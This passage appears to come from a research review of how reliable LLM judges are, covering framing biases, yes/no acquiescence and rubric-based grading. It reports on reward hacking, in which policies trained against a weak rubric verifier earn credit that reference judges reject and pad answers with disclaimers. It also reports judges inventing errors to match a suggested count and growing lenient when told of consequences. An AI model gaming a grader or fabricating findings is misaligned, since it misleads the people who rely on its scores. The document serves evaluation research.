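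Telling a model to look for a false presupposition may also help less when the text doesn't contain the contradiction, because the instruction can't supply facts the model doesn't know. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 1,000 questions from Reddit users, half of them with a false presupposition. Qwen2.5-7B had to say directly whether each question's premise was sound. Its average score was 0.93 for the sound questions and 0.84 for the others, so it approved most false premises even when it had nothing else to check. A larger model would probably know more of the relevant facts.

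### False assumptions in judging tasks

Critique prompts come closest to the Loftus experiments. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, had six models look for language errors in 123 passages, each with three to seven errors. The prompt overstated or understated the number of errors in the passage by two. The four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors with the high number than with the low one, close to the difference of four between the two numbers. In one passage, GPT-4o reached the high number by inventing errors. The two Gemini models' counts rose by only 0.1 to 0.2, but they also missed many errors regardless of the prompt.

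Stating only that errors existed had a weaker effect. When Yang replaced "Does this text have errors?" with "This text has errors—find them", only two models showed a clear increase in reported errors, about 0.6 per passage. Every passage did contain errors, so the experiment doesn't show how the new wording would affect a model's report on a text without any.

In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested a false assumption of this kind. They gave models a correct solution and a flawed solution to a brainteaser, and told them to fix the correct one using the flawed one. More than 60 percent of the time, the models agreed that the correct solution was wrong, and they very rarely defended it. The test used only 14 problems, and its prompt combined two false assumptions: that the correct solution had a fault and that the flawed one was reliable.

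*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how false presuppositions affect AI judges. The researchers replaced the reference answers in four question-answering datasets with false ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference supplied. For each question, the judge graded one answer that matched the false reference and one that matched the original. On science questions with randomly chosen false references, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent.

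A judge that used only its own knowledge would accept the original answer and reject the one that matched the false reference. Both verdicts would be wrong, so it would score 0 percent. A judge that accepted an answer only if it agreed with both the reference and its own knowledge would reject both answers and score 50 percent. GPT-4o scored near 50 percent, which fits the second pattern. Lee and colleagues found that the largest drop in accuracy came from judges rejecting answers that matched the false reference.

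GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every dataset. On the science questions, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 14 points and the ordinary version lost 49. Lee and colleagues treat following the reference as the right behaviour, which makes sense when a fact has changed since the judge's training. If the reference is wrong, a judge that follows it, like GPT-5, would reward wrong answers and reject right ones. A judge like GPT-4o would often reject both, which would avoid rewarding the wrong answers but still give the right ones no credit. Faulty evaluations are a practical concern, since *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who re-graded answers found broken evaluations in leading benchmarks.

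A judge's own knowledge also doesn't protect it from a false reference when the judge holds the same false belief. In those cases, judges followed the false reference about as well as a true one. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found a related problem with judges that first write their own answer and use it as the reference. They became better at spotting wrong answers when their own answer was right, but they penalized correct answers when it was wrong.

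Prompting changed how much GPT-4o relied on the reference but didn't resolve the conflict. Telling it more firmly to follow the reference reduced the loss on science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, while step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. The judges could answer only "correct" or "incorrect". A third option for references that look wrong would let a person check those cases.

**False or reversed criteria.** The evidence on rubrics is less direct. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the meaning of criteria from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and had Qwen2.5-7B grade the same answers again. Its verdict changed for only 16.8 percent of one model's answers and 32.2 percent of another's. The paper's standard, that every verdict should change, is too strict. For example, an answer that gives no dose meets neither "gives the correct dose"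 nor "gives an incorrect dose", so its verdict should stay the same. Still, rates this low suggest that the criterion's meaning often had little effect on the verdict.

Judges can also replace a criterion with a rule of their own. In an example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a judge rewarded a reply for using English because the user had written in English, instead of applying the stated criterion. Such a judge might disregard valid criteria as well as false ones. Adding more judges won't necessarily expose the problem, because they can agree on a flawed interpretation of a rubric (*PReMISE*, 2026).

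### Stakes in the context

A prompt can also include the consequences of the verdict, such as "Low scores will lead to retraining." That warning presupposes nothing about the answer and gives no evidence of its quality, so it shouldn't affect the verdict.

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three judges label the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe, with and without one extra sentence about consequences. The sentence gave one of three consequences: low scores would lead to the evaluated model's retraining, low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

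The judges became more lenient, mostly towards subtly harmful answers. On HarmBench requests, they labeled 33 to 39 percent of these answers unsafe with the neutral prompt, and this share fell by 6.0 to 7.1 percentage points when the prompt mentioned retraining. The largest drop, from 33.1 to 23.3 percent, came from a version of DeepSeek-R1 whose prompt mentioned release to millions of users, although this could have been a reason for more caution. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in this judge's written reasoning, so someone reading it would probably have missed the effect.

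Leniency sometimes corrected errors. Qwen2.5-72B had wrongly labeled 10.0 percent of the clearly safe answers to HarmBench requests as unsafe, and each of the three sentences reduced this to 7.3 percent. But in most cases the judges also missed more of the openly harmful answers.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper counts 58 of 72 results as lenient and calculates that chance would almost never produce so many, but the 58 include results with no change. For some refusals, the judge had never chosen "unsafe", so it couldn't have become more lenient.

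It is also unclear whether the stakes caused the shift. The neutral prompt had no extra sentence, and in Zhang's study of safety benchmarks, rewording alone moved harmful rates by similar amounts. All three sentences pushed verdicts mostly in the same direction, whether they threatened the evaluated model or promised it a reward. That could be a general reaction to consequences, or to any added sentence about the evaluation. A control sentence of similar length, such as one about where the system stores the scores, would help separate these explanations. Developers can avoid the risk by leaving consequences out of the prompt, since deciding whether an answer is safe doesn't require them.

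## Yes/no verification: telling a judgment from a habit of answering

The judges in the stakes experiment could reply only "safe" or "unsafe". Developers like two-way verdicts because they cost very little, a program can count them without interpreting them, and a person can audit each one by checking a single property of the answer. In at least half of all pairs, both answers get the same verdict and can't be ranked, but a team can count these ties. A yes or no also mixes the judge's opinion of the answer with its habits of answering, which is harder to detect.

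A single yes/no reply doesn't separate a judge's verdict from a bias towards a particular word or position in the list of options. If the prompt is "Does the seasons answer contain a factual error? Reply yes or no", a judge that replies "yes" may have detected the July mistake, but it may also just be biased towards the word "yes" or usually pick the first option.

### Asking the question both ways

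The simplest test is to ask a question and then its negation. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of Llama-2-70B, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. These answers contradict each other, so one of them can't have been based on knowledge about albatrosses.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, ran this test with 14 judges on four tasks. The judges decided whether answers were truthful, whether texts were toxic, whether sentences were grammatical, and whether replies gave real help with a prohibited request (jailbreak detection). Every item came with a positive question, such as "Is the text toxic?", and a negative one, such as "Is the text non-toxic?" The prompts told judges to think step by step and give a one-sentence reason before the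 final yes or no. A judge was inconsistent on an item if it gave the same reply to both questions. The table shows how often this happened for six of the judges.

| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
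| Qwen 2.5-14B | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% |

A judge that tossed a coin would be inconsistent half the time. The two smallest judges in the table were inconsistent more often than that, so they must have repeated one word regardless of the question. Random variation explains little of the inconsistency in the best judges. When Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times on identical prompts, its verdicts disagreed on only 0.8 percent of items.

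Average inconsistency across all 14 judges was highest for jailbreak detection (25.5 percent), followed closely by truthfulness (25.1 percent). Small judges raise both averages, but the four OpenAI judges were also least consistent on jailbreaks, averaging 9.8 percent inconsistency compared with 3.6 percent for toxicity. Some of the difference between tasks may come from how the researchers worded the negative questions. They asked whether an answer was "not truthful", and a "no" to a question containing "not" is ambiguous in ordinary English. They avoided this problem in the grammar task by asking whether a sentence was "incorrect".

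The written reasons didn't prevent contradictions. One reply in the jailbreak set described a video game glorifying violence against civilians. GPT-5 said yes when asked whether the reply provided concrete guidance, and listed specific design elements. It also said yes when asked whether the reply avoided concrete guidance, saying the description was only high-level. Someone who read only one of these verdicts would probably have found it reasonable.

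### Why some judges lean towards yes and others towards no

Survey researchers use the term *acquiescence* for a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) cites an estimate that it changes people's answers by about 10 percent. Hwang and colleagues measure it in judges by subtracting the share of items with two noes from the share with two yeses and halving the result.

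By this measure, the Llama judges leaned towards yes and the OpenAI judges towards no, while the Qwen judges leaned different ways depending on their size. The scores look small (+2.4 points for Llama 3.3-70B and −1.4 for GPT-5) because most replies were consistent. But roughly four in five of Llama 3.3-70B's contradictions were double yeses, and roughly four in five of GPT-5's were double noes. An inconsistent judge can also score near zero. Llama 3.2-1B scored +0.2 because its many double yeses and double noes almost cancelled out.

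Hwang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning or alignment training could explain the differences between families, but they didn't test this. After they adjusted for each judge's overall tendency, replies still leaned about 3 points towards yes on grammar and toxicity questions and about 3 points towards no on truthfulness and jailbreak questions. These shifts are as large as most judges' overall leanings, so a judge that leans towards yes on one task may not do so on another.

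Braun's study is often read as showing that language models are biased towards "no", but it found a clear pattern only in English. It tested five models on nine classification tasks with legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral prompt asked what kind of clause a text was and offered two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void". Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was valid. In English, switching from the neutral prompt to the plain yes/no question raised the number of replies equivalent to the second label by 31 to 203 percent. GPT-4o, for example, chose the second label for 37 percent of the texts with the neutral prompt and replied "no" for 63 percent with the yes/no question. Braun concludes that models favour the word "no" in English whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

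The evidence from the "disagree" questions doesn't support this conclusion. Replying "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means choosing the first label, but Braun compares the number of noes with how often the model had chosen the second. Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" versions directly, as Hwang and colleagues would, shows that four of the five models answered yes to both more often than no to both, by 20 to 30 percent of all texts. GPT-4o did each almost equally often. In Braun's English counts, the models chose the first label less often in all the yes/no versions than when choosing between the two labels, even when choosing it required a "no". The models may have applied a stricter standard when asked to confirm one label than when asked to choose between two.

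*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found that some models are strongly biased towards yes and others towards no. It reports that current reasoning models still have extreme biases of this kind.

### Separating the verdict, the word and the position

A contradiction between two versions of a question shows that something other than the answer affected the judge, but it doesn't show what. Reversing the polarity changes both which word expresses a given verdict and where that word appears in the list. To separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position, a tester also has to vary the printed order, which takes four prompts for the seasons answer.

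| Question | Printed options | Reply that reports an error | Its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer contain a factual error? | yes or no | yes | first |
| Does the answer contain a factual error? | no or yes | yes | second |
| Is the answer free of factual errors? | yes or no | no | second |
| Is the answer free of factual errors? | no or yes | no | first |

A judge that detects the error and has no answering habit reports the error in all four cases. One that always answers "yes" reports it only in the first two, and one that always picks the first option reports it only in the first and last.

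Huang applied this design to ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, with various reasoning settings, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Each dilemma is a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and following the rule. The models had to say whether they approved of breaking the rule or, in other prompts, whether they opposed it.

Let *p*<sub>+</sub> be how often a model endorses that course when endorsing it takes a "yes" ("Do you approve?"), and *p*<sub>−</sub> how often it does so when endorsing it takes a "no" ("Do you oppose?"). Then

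$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

where *z* is the model's stance and *b* its bias, both between −1 and 1. Suppose a model endorses the course 90 percent of the time in the first case and 50 percent in the second. Then *z* = 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4 and *b* = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. It moderately favours the course, and it is also pulled towards "yes". An unbiased model with the same stance would endorse the course 70 percent of the time with either question, giving *z* = 0.4 and *b* = 0. A model that always said "yes" would have *z* = 0 and *b* = 1.

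Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, use a sum that looks the same as Huang's *z* but measures bias. They add how often a model *agrees* with "They should do it" to how often it agrees with "They should not do it", then subtract 1. In the example, the model would agree 90 and 50 percent of the time, so the bias is 0.9 + 0.5 − 1, which is again 0.4.

To divide the bias between word and position, Huang calculates *b* once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first:

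$$b_{\text{word}} = \frac{b_{\text{yes first}} + b_{\text{no first}}}{2}, \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \frac{b_{\text{yes first}} - b_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias in the experiment. With "yes" first, *b* was −0.91, and the two components imply about −0.49 with "no" first. The average, −0.70, is a pull towards the word "no", and half the difference, −0.21, is a pull towards the second option. When "yes" came first, "no" was the second option, so the two pulls added together. The exact values are uncertain because many of the model's replies had no readable yes or no, which left only 43 percent of the planned four-prompt sets complete.

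### How a biased model can pass a flipped-question test

The word component still combines two things, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. Huang separates them with neutral labels. One prompt asks whether the model approves and tells it to reply "A" for yes or "B" for no. The prompts vary which letter means yes, which letter comes first, and whether the verb is "approve" or "oppose", which makes eight combinations. Averaging over them cancels any preference for a letter or a position. Huang calls the remaining bias towards the affirmative verdict, whether that means approving or opposing, *verdict attachment*.

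GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on ordinary yes/no questions. Its *b* was −0.08, with an uncertainty range that included zero, and its word component was −0.03. With neutral labels, however, its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest of any model. Given its stance of −0.28, it therefore endorsed the rule-breaking course about 57 percent of the time when endorsing it was the affirmative verdict, but about 15 percent of the time when endorsing it was the negative verdict. The attachment also appeared when Huang replaced the letter labels with numbers or symbols.

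A flipped yes/no question misses this because it measures only the combined effect of the word and the verdict. If Luna's bias towards the affirmative verdict was +0.42 there too, a word bias of about −0.45, towards "no", would have hidden it. Alternatively, the verdict bias may be weaker with ordinary yes/no replies and become strong only when the model has to translate its verdict into an arbitrary label. In that case, using A/B labels to avoid a word bias would introduce a strong bias towards the affirmative verdict.

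The result also depends on how the experimenter reverses the question. Huang repeated the test with pairs of questions about opposite courses of action, instead of switching "approve" to "oppose", so that "yes" to one favoured breaking the rule and "yes" to the other favoured following it. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which could be due to chance, while its word component grew from −0.03 to −0.29. A flipped-question test with this wording would have revealed a bias. The +0.42 therefore applies to Luna only with the approve/oppose wording, and a team can't use it to correct Luna's other verdicts.

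More reasoning usually reduced the largest biases, but not evenly. Luna's verdict attachment fell to +0.32 at low effort and +0.22 at high effort, while its result on the usual flipped-question test barely changed, so that test would not have shown the improvement. Requesting reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model produces any. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 produced none in 99 percent of calls.

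### Why bias is strongest in close cases

A low average bias can mean that the model resists the wording or that the test cases were easy. Huang separates these explanations with the formula

$$p_\pm = \text{logistic}\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

Here θ is the model's stance on a dilemma (measured separately, from ratings), *m* is how far the wording shifts that stance, and *s* is how gradually the model moves from rejecting to endorsing a course of action as its stance changes. Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.2. On a dilemma where the model is undecided (θ = 0), its two endorsement rates are 73 and 27 percent, so the bias is 0.46. Where it is strongly in favour (θ = 1), they are 99.8 and 98.2 percent, and the bias is less than 0.02. The wording shifts the stance by the same amount in both cases, but it changes the verdict only when the model is undecided.

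GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had almost no word bias. The test had a good chance of finding a bias, because the model was nearly undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis. Gemini 3 Flash also looked unbiased, but it was nearly undecided on only three dilemmas. The formula suggests that it had two biases in opposite directions, which were mostly hidden because it strongly favored one side on the other dilemmas.

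To check the formula, Huang used Claude Haiku 4.5's earlier results to predict its bias on ten new dilemmas. The predicted averages were close to the observed ones (−0.44 against −0.49 for the word, and −0.37 against −0.32 for position), but predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. The formula may therefore be useful for estimating a judge's average bias over a set of cases, but not for identifying which verdicts to distrust.

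### Graded, symmetrized and free-text answers

**Graded scales** avoid the two-way choice. Huang had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was, using 24 combinations of scale, wording and direction. A model's stance was its average rating of the rule-breaking course minus its average rating of the rule-following one. On a scale from −1 to 1, the stance typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent forms, while the yes/no bias reached 0.91. Ratings are also biased, but averaging over forms with biases in different directions cancels much of it.

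**Symmetrized answers** keep the yes/no format but use *z* instead of a single reply. This requires at least two calls per item, or four to also balance the printed order. It works poorly for heavily biased judges because |*z*| + |*b*| can't exceed 1. Sonnet 4.5 had a *b* of −0.91, so its average stance could be at most 0.09 in either direction. A team that needs individual verdicts can ask both versions of the question and send contradictory answers to a person.

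**Free-text transcription** removes the fixed reply. Huang asked the models to say in their own words what they would do, without using yes, no or a letter. A second model then recorded which course of action each reply chose, or marked it as having no clear commitment. Two transcribers from different model families agreed on 99.3 percent of the replies that both scored. They never recorded opposite choices in the 22,471 cases where both recorded one, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the reply had committed to a course. The transcribed decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the graded stances.

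The 99.3 percent figure shows that models can reliably read a plainly stated decision, but it doesn't measure whether the decision is good. Transcription is also harder when replies hedge or contradict themselves. Elkins and Chun had people classify 198 replies to ethical dilemmas, in which models first had to choose "agree" or "disagree" and then explain why. In 13 percent of the replies, the explanation supported the opposite decision. GPT-4o-mini classified the same replies correctly 81 percent of the time, but never used the categories for uncertainty and refusal. GPT-5-mini classified every reply as support or opposition. If a transcriber never records "no clear commitment", itKeeps the forced choice that free-text replies were meant to remove.

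Elkins and Chun's results also show that a forced choice can misrepresent a model's judgment. Based on their agree/disagree choice, 102 replies counted as endorsing an action, but human readers found that 39 of them did not really endorse it. Much of the problem came from the negative questions, since disagreeing with "He should not rob the store" counts as endorsing the robbery. Small open models appeared to endorse the actions 24 percent of the time with "should" and 77 percent with "should not", but they agreed with only about a quarter of the statements of either kind. They tended to disagree, although the paper calls these models the most acquiescent.

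### From moral dilemmas to factual and safety checks

Huang tested models on their own moral choices, while most AI judges check whether someone else's answer meets a criterion. Moral dilemmas are meant to be difficult, so they include many close cases, where wording changes the verdict. A judge that checks whether an answer gives the right capital of France should be less affected. This fits the results of Hwang and colleagues, whose best judges contradicted themselves on about 6 percent of items. But when most cases are easy, the average can be low even if the rate is much higher on borderline cases, such as replies that give partial help with a harmful request, where a safety team most needs the judge.

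Contradictions are easier to interpret in factual checks. A person can decline to approve or oppose a course of action without contradicting themselves, but an answer either contains a factual error or doesn't. If a judge labels the seasons answer both as containing an error and as free of errors, one verdict must be wrong.

Free text may help less with these checks than it did with the dilemmas. GPT-5 gave opposite assessments of the same reply in its two explanations about the violent game, so even a perfect transcription would have preserved the contradiction. Huang's free-text prompt avoided this because its question, "What would you do?", wasn't worded positively or negatively. The equivalent for a judge would be an open question such as "How accurate is this answer?", but Huang didn't test that.

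One-sided verdicts also seem to be a serious problem in correctness checks. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models label feedback on students' Python programs as valid or invalid. Most accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would be about 91 percent accurate, slightly worse than one that accepted everything. *Large Language Models are Skeptics* (2024) found the opposite tendency in question answering, where models often denied true statements.

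Jain and colleagues call the tendency "agreeableness", but judges that couldn't find the mistakes would give the same results. Also asking "Is this feedback invalid?" would help separate these explanations. If a judge had called the feedback valid because it missed the mistakes, it would consistently answer no. A judge with a habit of agreeing would sometimes answer yes to both questions.

Their corrections work in either case. Taking a majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19 percent of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected caught 31 percent, while still accepting 95.5 percent of the valid feedback. A second method uses some human labels to estimate how often each judge accepts valid and invalid items. If a judge accepts 96 percent of valid items and 75 percent of invalid ones, and a model's true share of valid items is *g*, the judge will accept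 a share of

$$P = 0.96\,g + 0.75\,(1-g)$$

If the judge accepts 90 percent of the model's feedback, then *g* is 0.15/0.21, or only 71 percent. With human labels for five models, this method estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the four-vote rule. The method corrects the overall rate but can't identify which accepted items are wrong.

Teams with access to a model's token probabilities can also subtract its general bias toward "yes" or "no". *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) did this for 12 open models. This removed the bias and improved accuracy, but the right correction depended on the model, the dataset and the prompt format.

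A team that can ask only one question can word it according to whether the judge leans towards "yes" or "no". A judge that leans towards "no" will miss errors when asked "Does this answer contain an error?" and raise false alarms when asked "Is this answer free of errors?" If missed errors do more harm than false alarms, the second question is safer. The team has to measure the judge's leaning on its own task first, because the same judge may lean the other way on another.

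## Rubric grading: what splitting a judgment into criteria fixes and what it leaves open

Each rubric item is a yes/no question, so the judge's habits in answering yes/no questions can affect it too. Whoever writes the rubric must also choose which questions to ask and how to combine the verdicts into a score. Either choice can make the score misleading, even if the judge gets every verdict right.

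### From verdicts to a score

If every criterion has a positive weight, the score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. Criteria that describe faults need a further rule. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an answer credit for each fault it avoids:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

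Here *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. The table applies the formula to the seasons answer and its corrected copy.

| Criterion | Weight | Original answer | Corrected copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the lean of the Earth's axis as the cause | 5 | holds: 5 | holds: 5 |
| Mentions longer days and more direct light | 3 | holds: 3 | holds: 3 |
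| Contains a false statement about the Earth's orbit | −4 | holds: 0 | doesn't hold: 4 |
| Score | | 8/12 = 0.67 | 12/12 = 1 |

The reply "I don't know" would get 4/12, because it contains no false statement. Zhang, Li and colleagues' formula, which subtracts points for faults, gives the three answers 4/8, 8/8 and 0/8. Both formulas rank answers to the same question identically and have the same effect in GRPO, a common training algorithm that subtracts the average reward for a prompt's answers from each reward and divides by the spread of those rewards. But the average scores they produce can differ widely. For one model's answers to HealthBench, Mahmoud and colleagues report an average of 0.212 with the subtracting formula and 0.474 with their own.

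A stricter rule accepts an answer only if it passes every check. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly small errors add up under this rule. If ten checks each wrongly and independently fail 5 percent of correct answers, only 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 percent, of correct answers pass. In one of the paper's experiments, allowing one failed check raised the share of correct answers that passed from 5.6 to 69.4 percent. With a weighted sum, an answer that wrongly fails a check loses only that criterion's points.

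### Why split a judgment up

A person who disagrees with a rubric score can see which criterion they would have judged differently, and a developer can change what counts toward the score by editing a criterion or its weight. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list these advantages, interpretability and controllability, among the main reasons for using rubrics in training. They also note that binary checklists are coarse. An answer that half meets a criterion gets either all of that criterion's points or none.

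Narrow questions also make the judge easier to test, because people can usually agree on the right verdict. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, two groups of people independently checked 2,458 criteria against research reports and records of coding agents' work and agreed on 90.4 percent. The best AI judges had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on met and unmet criteria) of 94.7 percent for the reports and 89.4 percent for the coding records. The human annotators averaged 94.5 and 90.5 percent, measured against the final labels.

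These results probably overstate how well rubric grading works in practice, because the researchers first removed criteria that were subjective or combined several independent conditions. The test also used a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, training keeps changing the policy's answers to raise the judge's scores, so it can expose judging errors that are rare in a fixed set.

### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

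Mahmoud and colleagues tested the effect of that pressure by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. An AI judge (the *training verifier*) supplied the reward. They ran the experiment with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers but had no influence on training.

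Their main measure, the *exploitation rate*, is the share of newly earned credit that the panel rejects. They compared the policy's answers at checkpoints 25 training steps apart:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

*N<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the verifier credits a criterion at checkpoint *t* but not at the previous one, and *J<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if all three panel judges reject it. The sums cover every criterion for 300 test prompts. If the policy gains credit for criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points and all three judges reject the one worth 3, the rate is 3/10, or 30 percent.

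| Training verifier | Agreement with panel (medicine, science) | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The problem also occurred with larger policies. With the weak verifier on medical questions, the rate started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

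A rising exploitation rate doesn't prove that the policy is getting worse, because the rate also rises when genuine improvements run out. But with the weak verifier, the medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score the verifier gave the policy kept rising. With the strong verifier, the policy kept nearly all of its HealthBench gain.

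The two verifiers differ much less in an ordinary accuracy test. The test compares their verdicts on other models' answers with those of human experts, using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, and the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini was only a few points less accurate than the panel members, but that was enough for training to exploit. GPT-OSS-120B was about as accurate as the panel members, so some of the credit it gave during training and the panel rejected may have been deserved.

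Mahmoud and colleagues propose the *self-internalization gap* as a way for teams that can't afford a panel to decide when to stop training. It requires no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers calculate how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is removed. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak verifier's score never indicated that training should stop.

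### How false credit arises

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of rejected credit into three types. The examples here use the seasons answer, which describes only the hemisphere leaning towards the Sun.

| Failure | Share of cases | Criterion | Why a verifier might wrongly accept the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | 36.0% | Says that one hemisphere has longer days and the other shorter days | It states only the first half |
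| Implicit as explicit | 34.6% | States that the hemisphere leaning away has winter | A reader can infer this, but the answer doesn't say it |
| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | States that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January | It discusses the right topic but gives the wrong month |

In the last case, the verifier rewards the July error. The first type occurred even though the grading prompt told the verifier to mark a criterion as met only if the answer met every part of it.

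The weak verifier produced about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same. The researchers take this as a sign of a general weakness in rubric checking. However, their method couldn't reveal cases where the panel was wrong, because they assumed the verifier had failed in each case and asked GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, to explain why.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* separately compared judges with human verdicts and also found that they accepted partial evidence as full compliance. The judges made the opposite error too, sometimes requiring particular wording or reasoning that the criterion didn't mention. The panel members could also be too strict in this way, so a false credit in one study might be a reasonable reading of the criterion in another.

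### More complete but less accurate

Even a perfect verifier can only check what is in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong verifier to the original model on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they compared the answers without it. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

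| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. *Presence-based* criteria, which give points for including a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, had 90.2 percent of the total weight. *Absence-based* criteria, which check for errors or unwanted content, had 8.6 percent. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

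During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share for absence-based criteria fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The biggest gain, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, was for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among versions of the answer to the same prompt, longer ones met more presence-based criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length was unrelated to how many absence-based criteria they met.

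Answers that met more presence-based criteria also contained more false claims (correlation 0.20), but the share of their claims that were false was no higher (−0.01). This suggests that they contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. These are only correlations, though, and the researchers didn't test the explanation directly by training another model on a rubric that gave errors more weight.

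The smaller losses on HealthBench don't provide that test either. HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to absence-based criteria (22.5 percent), but they were used only to score the same trained model on different questions, not to train it.

### Are the rubric-free judges a better standard?

The argument for trusting the rubric-free judges is that they can consider the whole answer, including errors that the rubric's author didn't anticipate. All three models, from different companies, preferred the original.

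But their instructions in effect replaced the specific rubric with a general one that favored concise, accurate answers. The judges had to rate conciseness and relevance separately, and both scales marked answers down for padding. They also had to pay special attention to factual errors and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That contrast matches the difference between the trained and original models quite closely.

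The scale for factual correctness also counted errors. An answer with one or two minor errors got 5, and one with five or more false claims got 1. If two answers have the same error rate, the longer one will usually score lower. That may be appropriate in medicine, where every false statement can do harm, but the lower rating therefore doesn't show that the model became less reliable per claim.

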